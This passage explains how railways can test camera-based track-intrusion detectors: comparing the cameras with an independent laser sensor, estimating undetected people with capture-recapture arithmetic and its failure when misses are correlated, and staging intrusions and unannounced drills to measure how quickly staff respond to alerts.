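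Staff can check a much longer period with less work by comparing the cameras' alarms with those of an independent sensor. At a second crossing, Seibu Railway (西武鉄道) ran its cameras beside an existing laser detector for 332 days. The cameras raised 3,753 alarms, of which 101 were false. Staff then checked the video for every alarm raised only by the laser and found no one the cameras should have flagged. The comparison is stronger evidence about missed people than a count of valid alarms, but it cannot reveal a person whom both systems missed. This type of laser scans a flat plane at a fixed height, so it might miss someone lying on the ground.

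Two detectors can also give an estimate of the people neither of them flagged, if their misses are independent. With invented numbers, suppose that a camera flags 90 people, a laser flags 80, and 72 of these are the same people:

estimated total = 90 × 80 ÷ 72 = 100

Together they flagged 98 different people, so about two went undetected, and the camera's recall is 90 per cent. If 20 more people were lying down, below the laser's plane, and the camera missed them too, none of the three counts would change. The estimate would still be 100, although the true total would be 120 and the camera's recall only 75 per cent.

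Staged intrusions can fill this gap, because the tester knows that someone is there and can ask the actor to lie down. But TfL could put people on the track only outside operating hours, when there were no crowds and no sunlight on the cameras. A railway could stage some scenes at night and use a second sensor to look for misses during the day.

Safety assurance should also test the staff who check the alerts. A tester could play a recorded intrusion into the alert system without warning them, with safeguards against stopping a real train, and time their response. Repeating this over several months would show whether responses slow down as false alerts accumulate. To find out whether staff have come to rely on the system, the tester would have to withhold the alert, show the same recording on the ordinary station screens and see whether anyone notices.
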